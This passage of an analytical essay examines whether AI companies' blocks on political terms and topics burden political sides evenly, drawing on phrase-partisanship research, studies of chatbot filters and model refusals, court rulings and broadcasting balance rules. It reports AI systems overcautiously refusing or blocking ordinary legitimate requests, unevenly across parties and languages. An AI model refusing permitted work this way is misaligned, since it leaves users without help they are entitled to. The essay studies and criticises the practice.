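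If both parties use the phrase at the same rate, R·D′ equals D·R′ and the statistic is zero. It grows as the rates move apart. The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would work badly, because a phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said would top the list. The chi-squared statistic gives little weight to such chance uses.

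After removing phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. "Death tax" was the third most Republican two-word phrase. Republicans also said "personal accounts" and "tax relief" where Democrats said "private accounts" and "tax breaks". Luntz explained such choices in a 2005 memo, claiming that two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" Social Security, the public pension system, but only a third wanted to "privatize" it. So a user who switches to a substitute may still name the same policy but lose some of the original term's persuasive force.

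"Estate tax" and "death tax" are not equivalent opposing terms, because "estate tax" is also the ordinary name for the tax. In 2005 The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and even the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often. Blocking both phrases would stop campaigners on each side from using them, but also an accountant explaining the tax to a client.

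Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, extended this work to congressional speech from 1873 to 2016. They imagined a listener who has no idea which party a speaker belongs to and then hears one phrase. Partisanship is the probability that the listener, on average, then assigns to the speaker's true party. If Republicans choose a phrase with probability r and Democrats choose it with probability d, a listener who hears it should think the speaker is Republican with probability r ÷ (r + d). Averaging over both parties and all phrases gives:

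partisanship = ½ × the sum over all phrases of (r² + d²) ÷ (r + d)

Suppose "death tax" and "estate tax" were the only phrases anyone could use. Based on the 2005 counts, Republicans would choose "death tax" 89 per cent of the time and Democrats 15 per cent. A listener who heard it should be 85 per cent sure that the speaker was a Republican. Partisanship would be 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 means that a listener can learn nothing about the speaker's party from a phrase and 1 means that the listener can always identify it.

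Most phrases reveal much less than these two, but a speech contains many of them. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that a listener could have guessed a speaker's party correctly from a one-minute speech 54 per cent of the time in 1873–75, 57 per cent in 1989–90 and 73 per cent in 2007–09. Hofmarcher and colleagues, using a model that did not rely on party labels, also found that the parties' language in the Senate diverged from the early 1990s and that the divergence peaked around 2010.

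Most of this divergence came from the words the parties used for a given subject rather than from the subjects they chose. This suggests that blocking a whole topic would affect the two parties more evenly than blocking selected phrases, although it would also stop more requests.

The party a phrase is associated with can also change. "Minimum wage" was among the most Republican phrases in Congress in 1987–88 and among the most Democratic in 2005. A list that was balanced when a company wrote it can therefore become unbalanced without anyone editing it.

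Gentzkow and colleagues' figures also show that blocking two terms, each typical of one party, can look balanced and still affect one party more. In 2015–16, by their estimates, "climate change" made up 94 of every 100,000 phrases from Democrats and 23 of every 100,000 from Republicans. "Radical Islam" made up 22 of every 100,000 from Republicans and essentially none from Democrats. A filter on both terms would have caught 94 Democratic phrases per 100,000 but only 45 Republican ones.

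None of this predicts what users would do after a block. Gentzkow and colleagues assume that if a phrase disappeared, speakers would use the remaining phrases in the same proportions as before. They acknowledge that this is restrictive, because some phrases are better substitutes than others. A Republican who couldn't say "death tax" would presumably say "estate tax" rather than "natural gas". They also excluded every speaker who was neither a Republican nor a Democrat, so their measure leaves out third positions. And members of Congress rehearse their phrases, so people typing into a chatbot probably use less partisan language.

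### The blocked share

A more direct measure of a rule's effect is the blocked share, the proportion of one side's legitimate requests that the rule stops. It counts only legitimate requests, so a side's share doesn't rise just because its users break the rules more often.

Suppose supporters of side A and supporters of side B each make 1,000 legitimate requests. A's label appears in 600 of the requests from A's supporters, B's label appears in 300 of those from B's supporters, and nobody uses the other side's label. If a company blocks both labels, it applies the same rule to both sides, but it blocks 60 per cent of the requests from A's supporters and 30 per cent of those from B's.

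The company could make the burden equal by adding B's substitute terms to the list until the filter also stops 600 of B's requests. Both blocked shares would then be 60 per cent, and the total blocked would rise from 900 to 1,200. This is levelling down, because B's supporters lose another 300 legitimate requests and A's supporters regain none. A more precise rule that stopped only 300 of A's requests would equalise the shares at 30 per cent and reduce the total to 600. But adding words to a list is much easier than making a filter more precise.

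Google did something similar in 2021 with the tool that advertisers use to find YouTube videos to advertise on. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) reported that advertisers couldn't search for "Black Lives Matter" or "Black power" but could search for "White lives matter" and "White power". According to Business Insider's *Google blocks terms associated with hate speech* (2021), Google responded by blocking several terms associated with hate speech, but it also blocked more terms about racial and social justice, including "Black excellence". Google had an obvious reason to block "White power", but it is hard to see what harm "Black excellence" was doing.

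The blocked share is also flawed because it counts every refusal as a complete loss. In the invented example, suppose A's supporters reword 400 of their 600 blocked requests and get what they wanted, while B's supporters do so with only 50 of their 300. B has then lost 250 requests for good and A has lost 200, although the filter blocked twice as many of A's. If the company had looked only at the blocked shares and added B's substitutes to the list, it would have increased B's losses, which were already larger.

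### Evidence from real filters

There seems to be little published evidence on whether political filters overblock one side more than the other. The closest is Dormuth and colleagues' test of the chatbot WAHLWEISE in February 2025. They asked it for the parties' positions on 54 terms from the website of Germany's domestic intelligence service, which monitors extremism, and its filter blocked 43. They did not break this result down by political side, but their list of terms makes it possible. The filter blocked all 13 left-wing terms and 19 of the 24 terms connected with the far right or with the Reichsbürger, a movement that rejects the legitimacy of the German state. The chatbot answered the question about "Rechtsextremismus" (right-wing extremism), but the filter blocked the same question about "Linksextremismus" (left-wing extremism).

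This difference is smaller than it looks. For four of the five right-wing terms that the filter let through, the chatbot replied only that it lacked context, so users got an answer about just one of the 24. It is also unclear which side loses when a filter blocks "left-wing extremism", since a conservative voter may be asking. The counts also don't measure the share of requests blocked, because nobody knows how often voters asked about each term. The left-wing terms included "socialism", which comes up in ordinary political argument, while many of the right-wing ones were names of small extremist groups. The difference in lost requests could therefore be larger than the difference in the counts.

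There is more evidence on refusals by language models, which may come from training rather than a filter. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested 18 models on 45 political topics and found that they refused more often when asked for negative aspects of Biden's policies or positive aspects of Trump's. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) found that models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often to write disinformation about British Labour MPs than about Conservative ones. Both patterns favour the left, but refusing to write disinformation isn't overblocking. These results are more than two years old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

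Newer studies tend to sort refusals by something other than political side. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Because the requests were for encyclopedia text, the results can't show whether one side's requests would have failed more often. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) similarly argues that a high rate of political refusals does not by itself show the political structure of a model's restrictions.

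In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that overblocking differed by social group. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech, and overblocked material related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. This would probably hurt campaigns that talk about those groups more than campaigns that don't, but the study did not compare parties.

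The gaps between languages are much larger. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, put 100 questions about the 2024 European and American elections to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in ten languages. Copilot's election block stopped 96 per cent of the English prompts about the American election but only 20 per cent of the German ones. For the European election, it stopped 93 per cent in English and 23 per cent in Greek. Copilot was blocking a whole topic, which should have been easier to do evenly than blocking a list of partisan words. In a country where speakers of different languages tend to vote differently, a gap like this would affect some parties more than others.

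Such figures can also go out of date quickly. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the tests three months later, Copilot blocked 30 per cent of English prompts about the European election, down from 90 per cent.

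## How courts judge bans that cover every side

American judges have argued for decades about whether a rule that silences every side of a dispute is neutral. Their rulings impose no duty on AI developers, because the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, limits governments, not companies. As Chief Justice John Roberts told a lawyer for Texas during oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton* (2024), the amendment "restricts what the government can do". Microsoft can therefore block both "pro choice" and "pro life", or only one of them, without violating the First Amendment.

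The cases contain good arguments, since lawyers on each side had every reason to look for weak points in rules much like symmetric blocks. Applying those arguments to a company takes some care, because a government can fine people for what they say, while a company only withholds its product, and its users can often go elsewhere.

### Viewpoint and subject-matter restrictions

A viewpoint restriction limits speech because of the position it takes on a subject, such as a city's ban on posters opposing a new stadium. A subject-matter restriction limits all speech on a subject, such as a ban on any poster about the stadium, for or against. American judges call both kinds "content-based" and consider viewpoint restrictions worse.

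As Kozel (2022) explains in *Content Under Pressure*, courts usually presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute over an Arizona town's rules for signs, the Supreme Court added that a law whose text sorts speech by content faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent.

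Courts may strike down a ban even if it treats both sides alike. In *Consolidated Edison v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Court struck down a rule that stopped utility companies from enclosing leaflets on issues such as nuclear power with their customers' bills. The rule applied to leaflets for and against, but the Court objected to the "prohibition of public discussion of an entire topic". Such a ban can also favor one side. If nobody may discuss nuclear power, the existing policy on it is likely to continue.

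The courts are more lenient about government property that exists for some purpose other than open debate. Parks and pavements are public forums, where the strict rules apply. Polling places and courthouses are nonpublic forums. Limited public forums fall in between, because the government opens them only for certain kinds of speech, as when a city lends out its theatre for plays. In nonpublic and limited forums, the government may exclude whole subjects if the exclusion is reasonable for the place's purpose and does not depend on viewpoint. Without that exception, a city that lent its theatre for plays would have to lend it for political rallies too.

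A specialised AI product is more like the theatre than the park. GitHub now limits Copilot to questions about software, and if a public body had the same rule, a court applying this test would probably readily approve it. The court would be less likely to approve the old list of forbidden words, because it could interfere with the programming that the tool exists to help with. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot invites questions on almost anything, so it can't easily cite the product's purpose as a reason to exclude politics.

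These categories are fairly recent. According to a critical history on Legal History Blog (2025), the Court adopted the phrase "viewpoint discrimination" in 1983, and the idea came from a legal elite of the 1970s that was responding to the growing power of public-sector unions and progressive nonprofits. If so, the people who first asked for neutrality between viewpoints had a political reason to do so. The test may still be good, but it came out of particular disputes rather than a definition of fairness that everyone already shared.

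### The Christian newspaper at the University of Virginia

U.S. Supreme Court justices argued most directly about bans that cover every side in *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* (1995). The university paid student groups' bills from a fee of $14 a semester charged to each full-time student. In 1990–91 it funded 118 groups, including 15 student media groups. Ronald Rosenberger and other undergraduates asked it to pay $5,862 to print *Wide Awake*, a newspaper that covered subjects such as racism, stress and eating disorders from a Christian perspective. The university refused under guidelines that excluded any activity that mainly promoted or expressed a particular belief "in or about a deity or an ultimate reality".

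The word "about" was important to the university's defence because it made the guidelines cover a newspaper arguing that there is no God as well as one arguing that there is. The university could therefore say it had excluded both sides.

The Court ruled for the students by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that the university had excluded a religious perspective, not religion as a subject. Other student papers could write about racism with the university's money, but *Wide Awake* could not because of its religious perspective. The university also excluded atheist perspectives, but Kennedy wrote that in a debate about racism, excluding several views is just as offensive to the First Amendment as excluding one. The dissenters thought that silencing many voices left a debate unskewed. Kennedy replied that they were assuming "all debate is bipolar",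 and that when several voices are silenced, "the debate is skewed in multiple ways".

He also objected that the guidelines were too broad. Read literally, they would deny funding to essays by Plato and Descartes on one side and by Karl Marx and Jean-Paul Sartre on the other. Plato might get money for an article about making pasta, but only if he kept his philosophy out of it.

Justice David Souter replied for the four dissenters that a viewpoint restriction means taking sides, by allowing one message and prohibiting the messages of "those who can reasonably be expected to respond". The guidelines applied to Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist advocacy, and to atheists and agnostics, so they denied money both to people who wanted to make converts and to people who wanted to argue with them. Souter thought that Kennedy had exaggerated the breadth of the rule by ignoring the word "primarily",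 which confined it to something like preaching. But he did not think breadth mattered. In his view, a university that funded only articles about pasta and cookies would be strange, but it would not be favouring anyone's viewpoint.

The two justices disagreed about which debate to look at. Kennedy looked at the debates about racism and eating disorders, which continued at the university's expense without religious or atheist contributions. Souter looked at the debate about religion itself, from which the university had excluded everyone. The case was so close because both descriptions are accurate.

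The same guidelines treated politics differently. They excluded "political activities" but defined these as electioneering and lobbying, and they explicitly allowed funding for groups that held unpopular positions. A student paper could therefore use university funds to argue for socialism, but a candidate's campaign could not use them. Kennedy described this exclusion without criticising it.

### Two slogans compared with a whole topic

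A block on "pro-choice" and "pro-life" seems to fit Kennedy's description better than Souter's, because the image generator still accepts abortion as a subject. Users can get a picture of a clinic, or of a couple talking over an unwanted pregnancy. But the block leaves some participants out of the debate by removing the names that two movements chose for themselves, and it also stops users from depicting a voter who rejects both labels.

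The block would probably also fail Souter's test. He would ask whether it lets a message through but stops the likely reply. A user who types "reproductive rights" gets a picture, while an opponent who types "pro-life" gets a warning. The company could fix this by blocking every label that either side uses, but that would block most of the topic.

One can object that a slogan is not a viewpoint. People who can't type "pro-life" can still type "anti-abortion", and a company may block a phrase for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Souter gave the example of a city that cuts the power to a rock band for using forbidden amplifiers. The city does not discriminate by viewpoint just because the band was singing against racism. Similarly, if Copilot Designer drew demons in response to both "pro choice" and "pro life", Microsoft could say that it blocked the phrases because of those images, not because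 of the views the phrases express.

A lawyer for the users might reply that this defence covers a phrase only if the phrase triggers the fault, and only while the fault lasts. If Microsoft added "pro life" only for balance, it blocked that phrase because of the position it stands for, and the defence fails for the term that made the block symmetric.

Souter's reading fits a ban on a whole topic much better. If a chatbot declines every question about an election, supporters of all parties lose its help, and none can use it to answer the others. The U.S. Supreme Court majority also accepted that a government may reserve a limited forum for certain topics. The two justices might well have agreed about such a rule.

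But a topic can be so broad that it becomes a perspective on other topics. Kennedy saw religion this way, and it is at least as true of politics. A chatbot might answer questions about hospital waiting times but refuse whenever someone asks what a party would do about them. Its maker may call this a ban on politics, but a user would find that the chatbot discusses waiting times and leaves out political views on them. An election is easier to treat as a separate topic because it has a date and a list of candidates.

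### How much depends on viewpoint

Kozel argues that American free speech law depends mainly on neutrality between viewpoints, whatever the courts say about content in general. Part of his evidence is that courts let governments restrict obscenity, defamation and commercial advertising because of their content, without demanding the strictest justification, and let governments exclude subjects from nonpublic forums.

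Kozel also rereads the cases that seem to condemn all content-based laws. In *Police Department v. Mosley* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance that banned picketing near schools but made an exception for labour disputes. The Court objected that the ordinance sorted pickets by subject. Kozel replies that it also favoured a point of view, because it allowed pickets supporting labour but not those protesting racial discrimination. He sees a content-based rule as a warning sign that officials may be suppressing ideas, and he would have courts apply a milder test where that danger is absent.

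In some settings, this helps the case for bans that cover every side. *Consolidated Edison* fits Kozel's view poorly, as he more or less admits, because the rule about leaflets did not advance either side. He also makes an exception for elections. If a government banned all discussion of an upcoming election, he writes, this "would raise the risk of official orthodoxy despite appearing evenhanded". So even a scholar who thinks that courts worry too much about content would not trust a government to ban discussion of elections, the topic that AI companies most often restrict.

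The Court has also extended "viewpoint" well beyond one side of a debate. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the trademark office had refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, under a law against disparaging trademarks. The band's Asian American singer wanted to reclaim the slur. The law protected every group from disparagement, but the justices found that it discriminated by viewpoint, since giving offence is a viewpoint too. Two years later, in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, the Court rejected a similar bar on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks. The office had refused controversial messages about drugs, religion and terrorism while registering more conventional ones on the same topics.

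Courts ask whether the speech a law restricts has a perspective in common, and Kozel concludes that the number of positions restricted is not decisive. A government list of "controversial" terms would probably fail this test even if it drew equally from the left and the right, because it would favour people with uncontroversial opinions.

That argument is persuasive for a company up to a point. A list compiled to avoid embarrassment, as Brendan Dolan-Gavitt suspected GitHub's was, does burden anyone with something uncomfortable to say. But under *Tam*, the government also cannot refuse a trademark for being a racial slur. Few AI developers would want to bind themselves to an equivalent rule, and the American rule is based on distrust of state power, which gives companies no reason to adopt it.

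### Minnesota's ban on political clothing

A court can strike down a ban that is neutral between viewpoints, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). That case is the closest match in American law to a filter for "political" content.

Minnesota barred voters from wearing political badges, buttons or similar items at the polls. Election judges, who are temporary workers, decided which items counted as political. If a voter refused to cover a banned item, the judges had to let the person vote, but they recorded the refusal, and the voter risked a fine of up to $300. In 2010 Andrew Cilek arrived in a T-shirt with the words "Don't Tread on Me" and the logo of the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group. He also wore a button saying "Please I. D. Me", although Minnesota did not require voters to show identification. By his account, officials turned him away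 twice before they let him vote.

The text of the opinion, as published by FindLaw, proceeds in stages:

1. A polling place on election day is a nonpublic forum, because the state sets it aside for voting. The state may therefore restrict subjects there, within reason.
2. The ban made no distinction between political persuasions. The challengers did not even claim that its wording discriminated by viewpoint.
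3. Its aim was permissible. Minnesota could decide that voters should have "an island of calm" and that a polling place is for choosing and not for campaigning.
4. The state still needed a sensible basis for deciding "what may come in from what must stay out", and it did not have one.

The problem was that the law did not define "political", which on a dictionary definition could cover a shirt that just said "Vote!". The state had issued guidance with five examples. Roberts, who wrote the opinion, found the first three clear enough: the name of a party, the name of a candidate, and support for or opposition to a ballot question. The fourth was "issue oriented material designed to influence or impact voting". Minnesota took this to include any subject on which a candidate or party had taken a stance. The 2016 Democratic platform alone included positions on more than 90 issues, all of which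 an election judge would have had to remember.

The last example, material promoting a group "with recognizable political views", was worse. Roberts pointed out that the World Wildlife Fund and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's have positions on public affairs. He asked whether a Scout leader who stopped to vote in 2012 should have covered his uniform, since both presidential candidates had commented on the Scouts' exclusion of gay members. The state's lawyer could not apply the rule convincingly. He said a shirt printed with the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, would be forbidden, but one with the First Amendment would be allowed.

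The U.S. Supreme Court's official summary notes that an election judge's own politics could therefore affect what he or she considered political. A neutrally worded rule would then be applied with bias. Seven justices found the ban unconstitutional. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, dissented on procedural grounds. She agreed with the majority about the ban's aim but thought the Court should first have asked Minnesota's highest court what "political" meant.

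The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service's *From Clamor to Calm* identifies the flaw as a lack of "objective, workable standards" for the people enforcing the ban. Morrison (2018), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, complained that the state could bring back virtually the same barriers by drafting them more carefully. Roberts mentioned California and Texas laws that were clearer because they tied the ban to candidates, measures or parties in the election, but he did not rule on their validity.

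An AI company that tells a classifier or a team of human raters to stop "political" requests faces much the same problem as Minnesota. Each rater has to decide whether a question about wildlife or the Scouts is political, and will probably notice opponents' politics more readily than friends'. A blocklist avoids this problem because a word is either on it or not. But users need to be able to read the list, and GitHub stored its list as hashes, which users can't read directly.

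Kennedy's reasoning in *Rosenberger* counts against blocking only a few partisan terms, while Roberts's in *Mansky* counts against blocking a vast and undefined topic. A rule that covers every candidate on the ballot, and nothing else, mostly avoids both problems. Midjourney's block on Biden and Trump was clear but left out the other candidates. Amazon came closer when it reportedly gave Alexa fixed replies about all the candidates, although that rule too could be unreasonable if it kept Alexa from answering plain factual questions.

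### Broad exclusions that survived

In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that barred anyone from asking for votes, handing out leaflets or displaying campaign posters within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. It is a rare case of a restriction on political speech in a public place surviving strict scrutiny.

The account of *Burson* in the *Mansky* opinion, at FindLaw, suggests why. The state could point to a long history of fraud, intimidation and disorder at the polls, and nearly every other state had a similar law. The ban covered campaigning for or against candidates, parties and ballot measures, a category most people can recognise. It was also small, applying to what the leading opinion called the "last 15 seconds" before citizens go in to vote, which the state had decided should be their own. People could campaign anywhere else and at any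 other time.

Few blocks on AI products have all of these features. Outside tests of Midjourney's generator had given the company evidence of harm, but its block lasted for months and applied wherever the user was and whatever the picture was for. A block on pictures of the candidates that lasted only for the final few days before a vote would be closer to Tennessee's zone.

*Lehman v. Shaker Heights* (1974) went further than *Burson*. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a city to refuse all political advertising on its buses while accepting other advertising. Souter relied on the case in a dissent, writing that a city with such a policy does not discriminate by viewpoint when it turns away someone who wants to support a particular candidate. The precedent is useful for defending a ban on a whole topic, and governments have defended bans on broadcast political advertising with similar arguments.

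*Lehman* is weaker support than it looks, though. Its leading opinion was only a plurality, signed by fewer than half of the justices. The case also dealt with "political" advertising, and after *Mansky* a city would have to explain where that category ends. An advertisement for a candidate is plainly political, but one from a wildlife charity raises the questions that Minnesota's lawyer could not answer. Finally, many people use chatbots to get information about politics, which is not why people ride buses.

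### European bans on visible signs at work

American judges look mainly at what a rule restricts and why, and they seldom reject an otherwise neutral rule because it burdens some speakers more than others. The EU's Court of Justice has considered unequal burdens directly, in cases about employers who forbid staff to wear any visible sign of their political, philosophical or religious beliefs. These cases concern discrimination at work rather than free speech, so they do not bind AI developers in how they treat users' requests, and neither do the American cases.

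In *WABE* (2021), a Muslim employee of a German nursery company who wore a headscarf challenged a ban of this kind. The court held that a ban on all visible signs of belief is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it equally to everyone. It may still be indirect discrimination, which arises when a neutral rule puts people of a particular religion at a particular disadvantage. For example, a Muslim woman who wears a headscarf may lose her job under a ban that does not burden employees whose beliefs require no special clothing. The employer must then show a genuine need for neutrality, apply the rule consistently, and restrict no more than is strictly necessary.

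In the same judgment, the court considered a shop chain's ban on only large, conspicuous signs. It considered this harder to defend than a complete ban, because it could amount to direct discrimination against people whose faith requires a large sign, and because small signs would undermine neutrality too. An employer who wants a neutral workplace therefore has a legal reason to ban the small cross as well as the headscarf. This is another example of levelling down, since banning a colleague's cross does nothing for the woman who wears a headscarf.

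*Commune d'Ans* (2023) concerned a Belgian municipality that applied its ban even to staff who did not meet the public. The court accepted that a public authority may impose such a ban to create a completely neutral working environment, if the national courts find it consistent and necessary. It also accepted that another authority could allow the signs. Employers have had considerable success in these cases, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

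It is a better test of a symmetric block than the American one, because it starts from what people lose. If a filter's blocked share is much higher for one side than for the other, the company would need more than equal wording to defend it. The company would have to show that there was a real problem, which Midjourney could do but GitHub, on the public record, could not. It would also have to be consistent, and Microsoft would find it very hard to explain why its Copilot chatbot blocked questions about the American election far more often in English than in German.

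### When a law demands neutrality from companies

Texas tried to extend the rule against viewpoint discrimination to private companies. Its law, HB 20, prohibited social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade group for platforms, sued to stop it. The lawyers discussed whether a platform could comply by banning a topic outright, though the case was not about chatbots.

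Paul Clement, representing the platforms, told the U.S. Supreme Court in February 2024 that they would "basically have to eliminate certain areas of speech entirely". He said a site that hosted posts on preventing suicide would also have to host posts encouraging suicide, and would drop both instead. Texas's solicitor general, Aaron Nielson, agreed that the state's law allowed this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked him about posts supporting al-Qaeda. Nielson answered that a platform could not accept posts against al-Qaeda and refuse posts in favour of it, but that if it wanted nobody to talk about al-Qaeda, "they can turn that off".

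Both men were speaking as advocates. Clement argued that the need to drop whole subjects showed what was wrong with the law, while Nielson argued that the freedom to drop them showed that the law left platforms plenty of choice. The Court did not settle the matter when it decided the case, together with a challenge to a Florida law, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). According to *First Amendment Inversion* (2026), the Court declined to rule for the platforms because they had not met the standard for challenging a law as a whole, but it endorsed their main claim about their own freedom of speech.

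Clement and Nielson's agreement still suggests how companies would respond to a legal duty of neutrality. A platform that removes praise of al-Qaeda but keeps news reports, history lessons and condemnations distinguishes between viewpoints, which the Texas law penalised. Removing everything about al-Qaeda is much safer for the company. Blocking only a pair of opposing slogans might not be safe enough, since on Kennedy's reasoning it could count as discrimination against two viewpoints instead of one. A cautious company would therefore choose the widest ban available, and would mostly remove posts that neither it nor Texas wanted to suppress.

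## Broadcasting rules on equal time and impartiality

Governments have imposed duties of balance on broadcasters for nearly a century. The main examples are the American equal opportunities rule, the former American fairness doctrine and the British standard of due impartiality. All three seek balance mostly by putting more speech on the air, but a station can often comply more easily by broadcasting less.

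### Matching access for candidates

The equal opportunities rule, Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, applies when a station lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document service, the station must then offer equal opportunities to all other candidates for the same office and may not censor what they say. The rule covers who gets access, so a rival can use the time to talk about anything.

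The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, explained in January 2026 guidance that what many people call the equal time rule requires comparable time and placement, not identical airtime. The FCC (2026) considers the likely audience, so a slot before dawn does not match one in the evening. Stations must record any free time they give a candidate in a public file, where rivals can find it. Rivals must then request their own time, normally within a week.

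In 1959 Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, demanded airtime to match news footage of the sitting mayor. The FCC agreed, applying the equal-time rule to news. Congress quickly exempted newscasts, news interviews, on-the-spot coverage of news events, and documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental. Each must be "bona fide", meaning genuine news and not a favour to a candidate.

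Section 315 also states that no station has to let any candidate on the air. Congress limited this freedom in 1971 by requiring stations to give or sell reasonable access to candidates for federal office. A candidate for mayor has no such right, and neither law requires a talk show to invite anyone.

### Covering controversies and contrasting views

The fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in 1949, was about issues more than candidates. It required stations to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. A station could choose the programme, the speakers and the length, and could balance a one-sided programme with a later one that presented other views.

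The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversies, so on paper a station could not achieve balance through silence. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this duty when it upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Broadcasters had warned that they would drop controversial subjects. The Court thought this speculative and said the FCC could make them cover such subjects if they did.

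The FCC seldom enforced the duty to cover an issue. It seems to have found a station in breach only once, in 1976, after a West Virginia radio station ignored a dispute over strip mining, a major local industry. It dealt with complaints about one-sided coverage far more often.

### Due impartiality

British law forbids broadcasters to air their own opinions on political controversies and current public policy, and requires them to preserve due impartiality on those matters. Ofcom, the communications regulator, defines impartiality in its code as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Under the code, broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time or include every argument. What counts as due also depends on the channel, what its audience expects and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach.

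The standard is stricter for major controversies. Broadcasters must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give those views due weight, according to the rule as reproduced by the Euromedia Research Group. They can do this in one programme or across clearly linked and timely programmes.

The British standard requires more judgement than Section 315, since someone has to decide which views are significant. It also lets a broadcaster give less time, or none, to a view that few people hold or that the evidence is against.

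### Three candidates in Texas

The 2026 Democratic primary for a U.S. Senate seat in Texas shows how the three standards differ. Jasmine Crockett and James Talarico both appeared on *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show. Crockett got about 17 minutes and Talarico about nine, according to Mediaweek's *The View is being investigated amid crackdown on equal time for politicians*. The conservative site NewsBusters names a third, more obscure Democrat in the race, Ahmad Hassan.

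If the programme did not count as news and each rival asked for time before the deadline, Talarico could claim about eight more minutes under Section 315 and Hassan about 17, raising the total from 26 minutes to 51. Hassan's lack of support would make no difference. In a primary, the FCC compares only candidates for the same party's nomination, so NewsBusters seems to be mistaken in saying that the show would also have had to invite the Republican senator John Cornyn.

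The fairness doctrine would not have entitled any candidate to a set number of minutes. If the interviews had dealt with immigration, the station would have had to air a contrasting view on immigration, though not necessarily from another candidate. Giving Crockett and Talarico equal time would not have met this requirement if they agreed on the subject.

Britain has no primaries of this kind, but the three could run against each other for a seat in Parliament. Under Ofcom's election rules, broadcasters must weigh candidates' past and current support. A broadcaster whose report about the constituency featured one candidate would have to invite the others with significant support to take part, and list everyone standing. Hassan might appear only in that list. If Crockett refused to take part, the broadcaster could go ahead without her, so her refusal would not keep her rivals off the air.

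Section 315 is clearly the most generous rule for lesser-known candidates. Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, a textbook account, reports that supporters value it for helping these candidates and those who cannot afford much advertising. This generosity also makes inviting the first candidate a burden for a station, which may then have to offer equal opportunities to that candidate's rivals.

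### False balance

Equal time works badly for disputes about facts. If nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, a debate between one of them and one opponent suggests an even split that does not exist, a problem known as false balance. Any standard that counts minutes or speakers encourages false balance, though Section 315 does not lead to it directly because it applies only to candidates.

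The word "due" in "due impartiality" is meant to keep broadcasters from giving minor views too much airtime. When a safety charity complained during an early consultation on the code that small but noisy groups often got too much airtime, Ofcom replied that its definition of due impartiality would be a sufficient safeguard. Under older BBC guidelines, due impartiality is often more than a simple balance between opposing views, and does not require "absolute neutrality on every issue".

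The wording has not always prevented false balance. In 2017 the BBC radio programme *Today* interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and critic of climate policy, who wrongly claimed that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. The presenter did not correct him, and Ofcom found the following year that the BBC had broken the rule on due accuracy. Correcting such an error requires saying more about the subject.

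An AI company that blocked both "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" would treat the two claims alike but stop people from learning which is true.

### How balance duties produce silence

A station that gives one mayoral candidate ten minutes may have to give ten minutes to each of eight others, and it loses the advertising it could have sold in that time. It has no such obligation if it invites no candidates. Macmillan reports that many stations avoided all political programming because of the equal-time rule, the opposite of what the rule was meant to achieve. From the late 1960s to the 1980s, many also refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films, since his opponents could have demanded matching free time. The films had no political content to balance, so the only people who lost out were those who wanted to watch them.

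The fairness doctrine gave stations a similar incentive to refuse paid messages from both sides of a ballot question. If a station aired one side's message and the other side could not pay, the station might have to carry the reply for free.

In its 1985 *Fairness Report*, the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine deterred stations from covering controversial issues. Much of its evidence was testimony from broadcasters about programmes they had dropped, advertising they had refused and the legal costs of defending themselves. The news anchor Dan Rather recalled that at the newspaper-owned Houston radio station where he started, the radio journalists worried about the FCC but the newspaper's journalists did not. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, in a case about a Syracuse, New York, television station that had run advertisements supporting a nuclear power plant.

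This evidence is open to doubt because most of the witnesses wanted the doctrine gone, and nobody could easily check claims about programmes that stations never made. The FCC had reaffirmed the doctrine in 1974 after considering much the same objection. It ruled against stations in only a tiny fraction of cases, although a station that won could still face a large legal bill.

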